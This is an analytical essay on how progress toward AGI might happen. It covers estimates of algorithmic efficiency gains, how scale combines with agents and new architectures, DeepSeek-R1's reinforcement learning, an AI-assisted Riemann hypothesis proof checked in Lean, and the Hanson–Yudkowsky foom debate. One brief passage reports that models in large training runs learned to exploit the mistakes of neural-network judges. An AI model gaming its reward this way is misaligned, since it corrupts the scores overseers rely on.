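Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total progress is calculated from its logarithm. The first two rows account for 88% of the progress. Most of the third row's gain comes from mixture-of-experts, which contributed a factor of about 2. The refinements that the team had tested one by one contributed only a factor of about 1.3.

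The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the figure of 3,360. The true gap is wider, because the estimate starts in 2014 while the 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023. Ho's rate would give about 90,000 for 2012 to 2023.

If most of the gain depends on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress is hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with no new ideas in them. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. This complicates forecasts such as the one by Genewein and colleagues, which multiplies yearly gains from cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms as though each would continue without the others. If spending stopped growing, some of the measured algorithmic progress would probably stop too.

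### How far the lines reach

The main weakness is extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the results over about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860. A cruder version of the same test gives a range from 17 to more than 2 million. In every case the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe still account for most of the gain, so the ranking of the improvements is much more certain than the total.

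Differences in tuning could also exaggerate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while almost nobody has done this for LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, agree that the transformer and mixture-of-experts depend on large compute. But they attribute a large portion of the gains to improvements that work at any scale, such as a better way of encoding word positions, and infer that progress could continue even if hardware were limited.

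Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) offers evidence for the opposite view. It cites two studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains from mixture-of-experts, which grew with compute, whereas Gundlach's team assumed a constant 2-fold gain. It also calculates that, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Those totals come from the first version of Gundlach's paper, which extrapolated to 2025 compute levels and attributed 91% of the gain to the two large improvements.

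### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may also be progress in choosing and making training text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Qwen3, a Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2, which has a practically identical architecture and training set-up. Qwen3 is far better, and Millidge credits this almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers.

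Millidge concludes from this that if a model needs experts to write out examples of every skill, it probably lacks the general ability to learn that AGI requires.

Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and proposed a test that would train old and new network designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did roughly this a year later in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text dataset, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data brought a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7.

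They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their totals suggest some overlap, though. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but their measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. That is about a third of the product, similar to the ratio of Gundlach's 7.9 to 21.7.

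Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over fully to frontier models. A small model needs carefully selected training text, while a very large one may learn more from a huge mixed collection than from a small clean one. They also think architecture work mattered mainly because it made big training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and easing memory limits. A gain measured on small models does not capture most of that benefit. The text collections behind the result are mostly selections from the same web scrape, so this kind of improvement draws on a finite stock of text.

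The data explanation and the transformer explanation also partly account for different things. Ho's team measured the penalty on fixed sets of ordinary text. Training on exam questions should raise benchmark scores a great deal but barely change that penalty, so better data explains rising scores better than it explains the 22,000 figure.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now gives weight to both. In an essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once training after pretraining is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so that rate would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, and their designs do not look different enough to account for this. Better data could explain part of the gap. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over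 the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than a design whose advantage depends on scale.

### What the label covers

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) separates several kinds of progress that forecasters group together. Apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Techniques that let models handle long texts also matter, but Byrnes couldn't quantify their effect. Engineering work to keep chips busy takes great effort, and its gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Better data is another category. Byrnes treats reinforcement learning, tools and image handling as changes that efficiency figures don't capture.

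This sorting leads Byrnes to doubt an estimate by Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run, and then returns to 60%. The engineers might call the recovery a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips would be counting the same compute twice. Byrnes has never trained a language model and says he feels odd correcting Amodei. Amodei may also have meant only the rate at the time.

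Byrnes checks the account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and data for 8. These multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to fit the total, so they show only that the account is consistent with the drop in cost.

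### Sixty times a year?

The highest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, it measures how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across levels was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Its best guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

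Each line runs through only a handful of models, and Ho points out that for one capability level the method yields an improvement of 30,000-fold a year. The method also measures how little compute a follower needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. A follower can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't give a developer a way to surpass the teacher, so a catch-up rate of 60 is a poor guide to how fast the frontier would advance with compute held fixed.

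In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one measure and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range of 1- to 50-fold. They excluded distilled models and assumed that the rate doesn't depend on scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
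|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Judgment; core learning methods since 2018 | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019 to 2025; data and model recipes | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012 to 2023; penalty on fixed texts | 2.8-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores, without distilled models | 6-fold |
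| Ho's essay | Judgment; includes training after pretraining | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates cover. Those at the bottom include post-training, and MIRI's also includes distillation, while those at the top cover only parts of pretraining. A forecaster who applies a rate from one row to the question in another could be wrong by a factor of ten for every year of the forecast.

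### Compute at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used statistics on finished models instead of experiments. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They converted each score *y* to log-odds, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%, and then fitted

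log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. For the last period it was 0.69 above the first, the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Oddly, the middle period's effect was already 0.70, so the regression shows no further shared progress after about the middle of 2024.

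The best model of the first period was Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after a correction for guessing. The best model of the last period was GPT-4.5, which scored 85% with about 5,000 times more training compute. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

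That figure depends on applying the same slope of 0.79 to models of every size. When the team fitted only the larger models from major developers, the slope was 0.47, at which compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two thirds. The compute figures for large proprietary models are also outsiders' estimates, though leaving these models out did not change the overall result.

Compute matters much less away from the frontier, explaining 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than others, and efficiency could differ more than 40-fold between models from the same company. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period.

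This study is compatible with Gundlach's. Its 809 models date from after the transformer had taken over, so the transformer's contribution is mostly hidden in the slope that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute. If Gundlach's curves are right, an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times more compute to match a well-balanced transformer of 2023. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the 10^25 FLOP that Ho's team gives as the budget of a frontier model in early 2024. In the smallest comparisons, however, the gain was 7.9, and the transformer looked like only a useful improvement.

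One discovery can therefore matter more than all the others and still have little effect until someone trains with enough compute. This makes such discoveries hard to recognise early. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale, and some ideas that look bad at small scale could work at large scale. Forethought adds that scale eventually makes a good idea hard to miss, since even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

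### Reinforcement learning and agents

None of these studies properly covers the methods behind the latest models. Gundlach's experiments include innovations only up to 2023. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models used while answering. When they included those models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Ho's 2024 study covered only pretraining.

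The figures for these later stages are rough. Ho's essay cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about 10 on science and mathematics benchmarks, and a 2023 study that put individual post-training improvements at 5 to 30. Patel and Han think the pace of pretraining is no longer the most important question because so much of the past two years' progress came from reinforcement learning.

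Reinforcement learning may well resemble the transformer in needing scale. It can only reinforce successes, so a model too weak to succeed even occasionally has nothing to learn from, and Forethought cites work in which small models reached their limits much earlier than large ones. But no one has published a curve of reinforcement learning's gains against compute like the one for the transformer.

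Benchmark results do not settle whether reasoning models were a breakthrough in this sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. The first reasoning models appeared several months later, so they can't have started the acceleration. The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

These measurements capture almost none of the progress in agents, because neither text-prediction loss nor a multiple-choice exam requires a model to use tools or keep track of a long job. A harness that tripled the length of the jobs a model could finish would not raise any of the pretraining totals.

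## How would scale, agents and new architectures combine?

Studies of past progress usually convert each improvement into an equivalent increase in compute and multiply the gains together, which assumes that the inputs combine this way. In a forecast where AGI needs larger models, better agents and new methods, that assumption can affect the result as much as the growth rates do.

### Three rules for combining inputs

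Suppose scale, agent software and architecture are three inputs, each with a value of 1 today. A developer can afford three doublings, and doubling any input costs the same. The developer can double one input three times, raising it to 8, or double each input once.

| How the inputs combine | One input raised eightfold | All three doubled |
|---|---|---|
| They add (average) | 3.3 | 2 |
| They multiply (product) | 8 | 8 |
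| The weakest sets the limit (minimum) | 1 | 2 |

Concentrating on one input gives the better result under the average, and the two plans tie under the product. Of these three rules, only the minimum favours spreading the effort, because the eightfold gain achieves nothing while the other two inputs are still at 1. The harmonic mean, a gentler version of the minimum, lets strong inputs make up a little for weak ones. It also favours spreading, by 2 to 1.4.

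Past measurements don't fit any one rule. The transformer's lead over the LSTM widened with compute, which is more than a fixed multiplier would give, but the gains from its separate parts overlapped, so the combined gain was less than their product. The apparent rule also depends on the units. If a test score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, gains that multiply in compute will add in points. A limit set by the weakest input looks the same in any units, so the most useful evidence for the synthesis view is a case where one input stopped helping until another improved.

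Economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model falls between the product and the minimum. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task in a production process has a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the result depends on the product of these qualities. Suppose a job needs an agent's planning, memory and checking, and each works half the time. The agent finishes 12.5% of its jobs, and perfect planning would raise that only to 25%. To finish 90% of jobs, the agent needs every part to work at least 90% of the time. Because quality can't exceed 1, the product behaves more like a minimum as the required success rate rises.

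The definition of AGI therefore affects which rule applies. A system missing one ability fails Hassabis's definition, but under OpenAI's charter, which covers only *most* valuable work, strength in some jobs can make up for weakness in others. Kremer's model also assumes that nothing can make up for a weak part, but in software an agent can often do so by repeating a step until a test passes.

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a theory of "recombinant growth," in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Twenty methods make 190 possible pairs, and forty make 780. Most pairs are useless and someone has to test them, so growth is eventually limited by the capacity to develop ideas, not by the supply of them. In AI research, much of that capacity is computing power. A new method gives researchers more combinations to try, and a larger cluster makes them more likely to find the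 good ones.

### How reasoning models joined three inputs

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model to combine a large pretrained base, heavy reinforcement learning and long reasoning before each answer. OpenAI kept most of the method private. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek began with a base model of 671 billion parameters. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers, and a program scored them by comparing the final result with the known answer or by running the code. The training rule subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided the result by the standard deviation. If 4 answers were right, each right answer would get about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made the answers with positive values more likely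 and the others less likely.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although nobody had shown it how to reason, it learned to check its work and try other approaches, and its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, both the score and the typical length jumped, because the model had already learned to use extra thinking. Letting it answer each question 16 times and taking the most common result raised the score to 86.7%.

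The training rule also makes the base model important. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same accuracy score, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If every problem were equally hard, a model that is right 15.6% of the time would produce at least one correct answer in 16 on about 93% of problems. At a success rate of 1%, that share would fall to 15%, and at 0.1% to less than 2%.

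DeepSeek ran into this limit when its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed, and it moved to larger ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, reports that a model with 32 billion parameters later scored 47.0% on the AIME when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on the large model's reasoning. The smaller model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but had trouble discovering it. Scale was the limiting factor in discovery, but once a large model had discovered the reasoning, smaller ones could learn it.

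*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) expresses this relationship as a scaling law. With reinforcement learning compute held fixed, a model with a lower pretraining loss earns a higher reward. More pretraining data also makes the reward rise faster as reinforcement learning compute grows, and a larger model has a similar but weaker effect. The two inputs are therefore complements in the strict sense, since one changes the return on the other. Reinforcement learning does more than pretraining to raise the chance that a model's first answer is right, while pretraining matters more for the chance that at least one of many answers is right.

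The study combined its law with the Chinchilla formula for pretraining loss, then compared 400 ways of splitting each budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning at each model size to find the best one. It concludes that spending on reinforcement learning should grow in proportion to spending on pretraining. That rules out a simple sum, under which a developer would put the whole budget into whichever stage improved the model more. It is consistent with either a product or a minimum, since both can favour proportional growth. The advice for the largest budgets is an extrapolation, because nobody trained those models.

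Microsoft AI (2026) followed a similar plan for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion parameters, of which only 35 billion are active at a time. It reports that performance improved log-linearly over a long period of reinforcement learning, with each tenfold increase in training adding a similar gain. Microsoft used no other company's model as a teacher. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

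Reasoning models are good evidence that scale and a new learning method depend on each other. They are much weaker evidence about agents and new architectures, the other two parts of the synthesis view, because DeepSeek used very little agent software and kept the transformer.

### What went into the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is an example of what people, a model and hand-written software can do together, and the published accounts make it fairly clear what each contributed.

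Alpöge supplied the direction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points. Finding repeated zeros requires calculus, which doesn't work on whole numbers. Alpöge instead used a chain of "theta lifts", transformations between families of highly symmetric functions, in which each link imitates a repeated zero.

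Claude suggested how long the chain should be: √*X* links for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. In a note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding Claude to the right setting and his awe as it then produced dozens of steps of this quality. His timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. The proof fits Weitzman's picture well because Alpöge had joined two quite different ideas that were both present in a simpler problem, and a rival company's earlier work had helped.

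Claude's written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense". Because a proof in this state would normally persuade nobody, he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) set out four checks the next day. First, the statement had to be the real Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Second, the code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted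 the full argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length.

Lean was essential in Kremer's sense, because without it the other contributions would have produced an argument that nobody could trust. It's harder to say how essential Alpöge was, since nobody has published an attempt in which Claude worked alone. There is some related evidence from August. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus describes Alpöge reproducing about half of OpenAI's first mathematical results from Astra within a day, using a Claude model that was already public. Marcus suspects that choosing which problems to attack mattered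 more than the new model. That may be right, but Alpöge had an easier task than finding the results, because Alpöge already knew which problems an AI could solve.

*AI and Chiral Fermions* discusses a second case, a 123-page physics paper by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist who was visiting OpenAI. Craig proposed a strategy for extending a 1998 result about simulating particles on a grid. After several rounds of revision with outside experts, GPT-6 Astra led the proof and ran tests that Craig's team had proposed, including checks in Lean. Craig had apparently never written about this subject, so the model supplied expertise as well as labour.

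In both cases a person chose the problem and the opening strategy, which an AGI would have to do itself. Neither account credits the success to a new architecture. Mathematical results can also be checked exactly, unlike the results of most work, so the same combination could do much worse at running a business.

### What a combined system would contain

If a hospital handed all its purchasing to a single AI system, a large pretrained model would read the contracts and medical guidelines, and a world model would predict what might happen if the hospital dropped a supplier. The harness would divide the work among several agents, which would reason longer about harder decisions. A separate program would check every order against the budget. The system would record each decision and, over time, change its own weights to avoid repeating its mistakes.

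| Component | Its job | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model | Knowledge and a good first guess | Exists |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Dependable action | Works well where a program can score the result |
| Test-time reasoning | More effort on harder questions | Exists |
| Memory for the job | Keeping facts and decisions at hand | Exists as notes and searchable records |
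| Coordination | Dividing work among agents and merging it | Exists, with gains that vary by task |
| Tools and exact checkers | Acting and catching errors | Strong in code and mathematics, patchy elsewhere |
| World model | Predicting the results of actions | Works in closed games and short robot tasks |
| Continual learning | Keeping new skills for good | Small experiments only |
| Choice of goals | Deciding what is worth doing | Mostly left to people |

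The upper part of the table comes close to describing products on sale. OpenAI says that Astra, running in Codex, can ask the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer on consequential ones. An agent without these modest abilities would need constant supervision.

The missing components could also interfere with the existing ones. Genewein and colleagues note that very large models may hinder test-time scaling, presumably because each word of reasoning takes more compute, so a developer may have to choose between a larger model and longer reasoning. A company can now test one set of frozen weights and run thousands of identical copies. If continual learning let each copy learn from its own customers, the copies would diverge, and the company would have to merge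 what they had learned and repeat its safety tests. None of the three rules in the first table accounts for inputs that make each other less valuable.

### Hassabis's bet and the parallel pathways

Hassabis is the most prominent supporter of the combined route. Late in 2025 he argued for pushing scaling as far as possible, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AGI might still need "one or two more breakthroughs". *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) lists the gaps he named: learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and stronger reasoning and planning. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as saying that Google DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that his bet is "you're going to need both".

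An even split of research effort is weaker evidence for complementarity than it looks, because a research director who believed that only one input was needed, but did not know which, might also divide the effort in half. Hassabis's change in his AGI forecast is more informative. He gave five to ten years at Davos, but two to three in a later interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine, republished as Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents. Hassabis did not announce that anyone had made either of the breakthroughs, so he must expect them soon or think that AGI needs less from them than he previously thought.

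Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since narrowed one of the gaps he named in January, learning from a few examples, at least in closed settings. His standard for creativity remains harder to meet. At Davos he said that inventing important new conjectures is much harder than solving existing ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts only as solving one, because Riemann had already posed the question.

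Genewein and colleagues discuss the later transition from AGI to superintelligence. They describe four pathways: scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. They think these are compatible, will probably advance in parallel at different speeds, and can strengthen one another. For example, more compute runs more agents. Agents that spend longer on a problem produce better text for training the next model, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at chess by learning from its own searches. Agents can also help find better architectures, which use compute more efficiently. All of these links already operate before AGI, so the argument also applies reasonably well to reaching AGI.

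Genewein and colleagues also expect researchers to pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling reaches a ceiling, so a new method might replace further scaling instead of complementing it. They do not estimate how strong any of the links between the pathways are, so a forecaster who simply multiplied the four pathways together would be adding an assumption to their account.

### Is the synthesis view too vague to be wrong?

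People could describe almost any future success as a combination in hindsight, as they already can with reasoning models. Someone who predicts "scale plus one or two breakthroughs" without naming the breakthroughs is therefore very unlikely to be proved wrong.

The combined view can be tested by predicting which input will stop producing gains and which improvement will restore them. The joint scaling law makes such a prediction about pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it would fail if extra pretraining data stopped increasing the gains from reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's small models, an input did stop producing gains, and the remedy was either a larger base model or a larger teacher model. For architecture, the comparable prediction is that agents with frozen weights and good notes will stop improving at a new job, while agents whose weights change will keep improving. Nobody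 has run this test at scale.

Hassabis takes a fair amount of risk by this standard, because he names the missing abilities and gives a date. Genewein and colleagues take less, because although they make the testable claim that they expect AGI to require some evolutions of the present recipe, they regard true paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to predict. The objection therefore holds against any version that relies on an unspecified discovery, but not against versions that name an ability, such as continual learning, and say what would count as succeeding without it.

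### Will general methods absorb the parts?

Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" suggests another objection. If general methods that use more compute keep replacing what people build by hand, a system of many components may be only a stage on the way to one large trained model. DeepSeek's results support this. Earlier reasoning systems relied on prompts to think step by step or on human-written worked solutions. DeepSeek removed both and let its model find its own strategies, and that model outperformed models trained on human demonstrations.

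DeepSeek still brought back some of the hand-built parts, because people wanted readable answers and more reinforcement learning on mathematics would not have produced them. The model trained with pure reinforcement learning mixed languages within a single answer, was hard to read and did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek trained its final version in several stages, beginning with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance.

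DeepSeek also kept the scoring program outside the model. It avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, the model learned to exploit their mistakes. Compilers and known answers are much harder to exploit. The general method therefore depended on a simple hand-built scoring program, and more training increased that dependence.

Lean is a clearer example of the same thing. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models, which are statistical and imprecise, with Lean's small checking program, which applies logical rules literally. If Claude had checked its own 250,000 pages, it might have missed the same errors it made in writing them. The checker was valuable because it was independent of Claude, and training a larger model on more proofs would not have provided that independence.

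The synthesis view is weakest where it relies on better agent software, because training can replace much of that software. The parts that check a model's work may still be necessary, even if they are small and easy to run, like the program that checks proofs in Lean. A model could write such a checker itself, but people would still have to run it separately from the model and have some reason to trust it.

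## Could a single breakthrough still decide the matter?

The synthesis view would be wrong if someone found a method that reached AGI without larger models or better agent software. People who expect such a breakthrough often treat three questions as one: whether AGI needs only one more idea, whether that idea would cause a jump (many years of progress at once), and whether one developer would be the only one to have it for long enough to matter.

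Whether a breakthrough is the last missing piece, whether it causes a sudden jump, and whether it gives its discoverer a lasting lead are separate questions. Continual learning might be the last missing piece and still improve slowly over several years. A discovery could cause a jump while AGI was still a long way off, and competitors could copy a decisive method within months. A last missing idea would fit the view that AGI will come from several advances combined, because it might complete a system that also needed scale and agent software.

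### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about whether a single breakthrough could decide the matter on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it again live in June 2011, as Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI's rapid rise to superhuman ability.

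In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control far more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) traced their disagreement to the size of the insights still to come about how thinking works in general. If those insights are few and powerful, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next one faster than all its rivals combined, and within weeks the AI might know more than the rest of the world.

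Yudkowsky drew his evidence mainly from human intelligence. By Hanson's account, he pointed out that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and that humans came to dominate chimpanzees completely. Both facts suggest that one general ability lies behind many skills. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a later discussion, he argued that brains that evolved to chip hand-axes and outwit other people could also design nuclear plants. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a small change to an ape's brain must have opened up many kinds of work at once.

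Hanson attributed the same facts to culture. Language lets people build up knowledge and pass it on, and culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, so humans could pull ahead without a much better brain design. He thought mental abilities might be correlated because of brain chemistry, or because clever people marry one another. He also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In his view, AI mostly lacked knowledge, an idea he took from Doug Lenat. Lenat had built Eurisko, an AI program that Yudkowsky admired, and concluded from it that a system learns faster the more it already knows. He then built Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge.

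Much of what followed supports Hanson. Language models became capable by training on trillions of words, and in Patel and Han's experiments newer data produced about three times the gain that newer recipes did. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic also score nearly the same on Epoch AI's index, so no team has a large lead. But Hanson admired the wrong way of acquiring knowledge. General learning methods, which extract what they need from raw text, have far surpassed Cyc. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, argues that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work. This seems too harsh, since in 2011 he was already citing the success of mass data over elegant theories.

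Yudkowsky can cite the transformer, a single design that now writes code, translates and proves theorems. By Gundlach's estimate, it accounted for most of the algorithmic gain up to 2023. He can also cite AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version improved from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. Language models support his view less well, because they needed enormous amounts of text and computing power. In 2021 he called their generality shallow and maintained that a deeper kind had yet to be found.

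### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AGI might work, makes the fullest recent case for one decisive discovery in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the human cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain must fit into a fairly small genome, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design. Neuroscientists do not know how the cortex does this, so at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

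Byrnes thinks that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that companies make up for it with huge amounts of computing and engineering. His test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He expects that language models will never do this, even with better agent software and further training.

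The suddenness comes from how the new method would learn. A language model begins by imitating people, so it becomes useful early. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did, and language models would outperform it at almost everything until it was close to human understanding. Byrnes compares such a system to children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language did. A language model trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar. An AI that could work things out this way would already have most of what it needed to surpass people.

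Byrnes therefore expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and at most about two years of calendar time. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the research needed at millions of person-years. Byrnes's account doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the leading indicator of rapid gains and possible jumps. If he is right, that indicator might give little warning.

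One objection is that someone would have found such a method by now. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be short. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it, and even the shortened proof takes about 76,000 lines of Lean. The proof is stronger evidence against another of his claims, that language models would remain research aids in the same category as search engines. Claude went well beyond that, although Alpöge chose the approach. The argument from the cortex doesn't depend on either point.

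### How much computing a brain does

Byrnes expects AGI to need about 1,000 times less training compute than GPT-4. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he explains why, starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through the brain's synapses (the junctions between neurons) every second, and that reproducing each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Reproducing them all would therefore take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

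Byrnes chooses 10^14, near the bottom of that range. He argues that using the brain's method should take far less computation than simulating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which roughly matches Byrnes's estimate for a brain.

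For training, he observes that a person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, which gives these totals:

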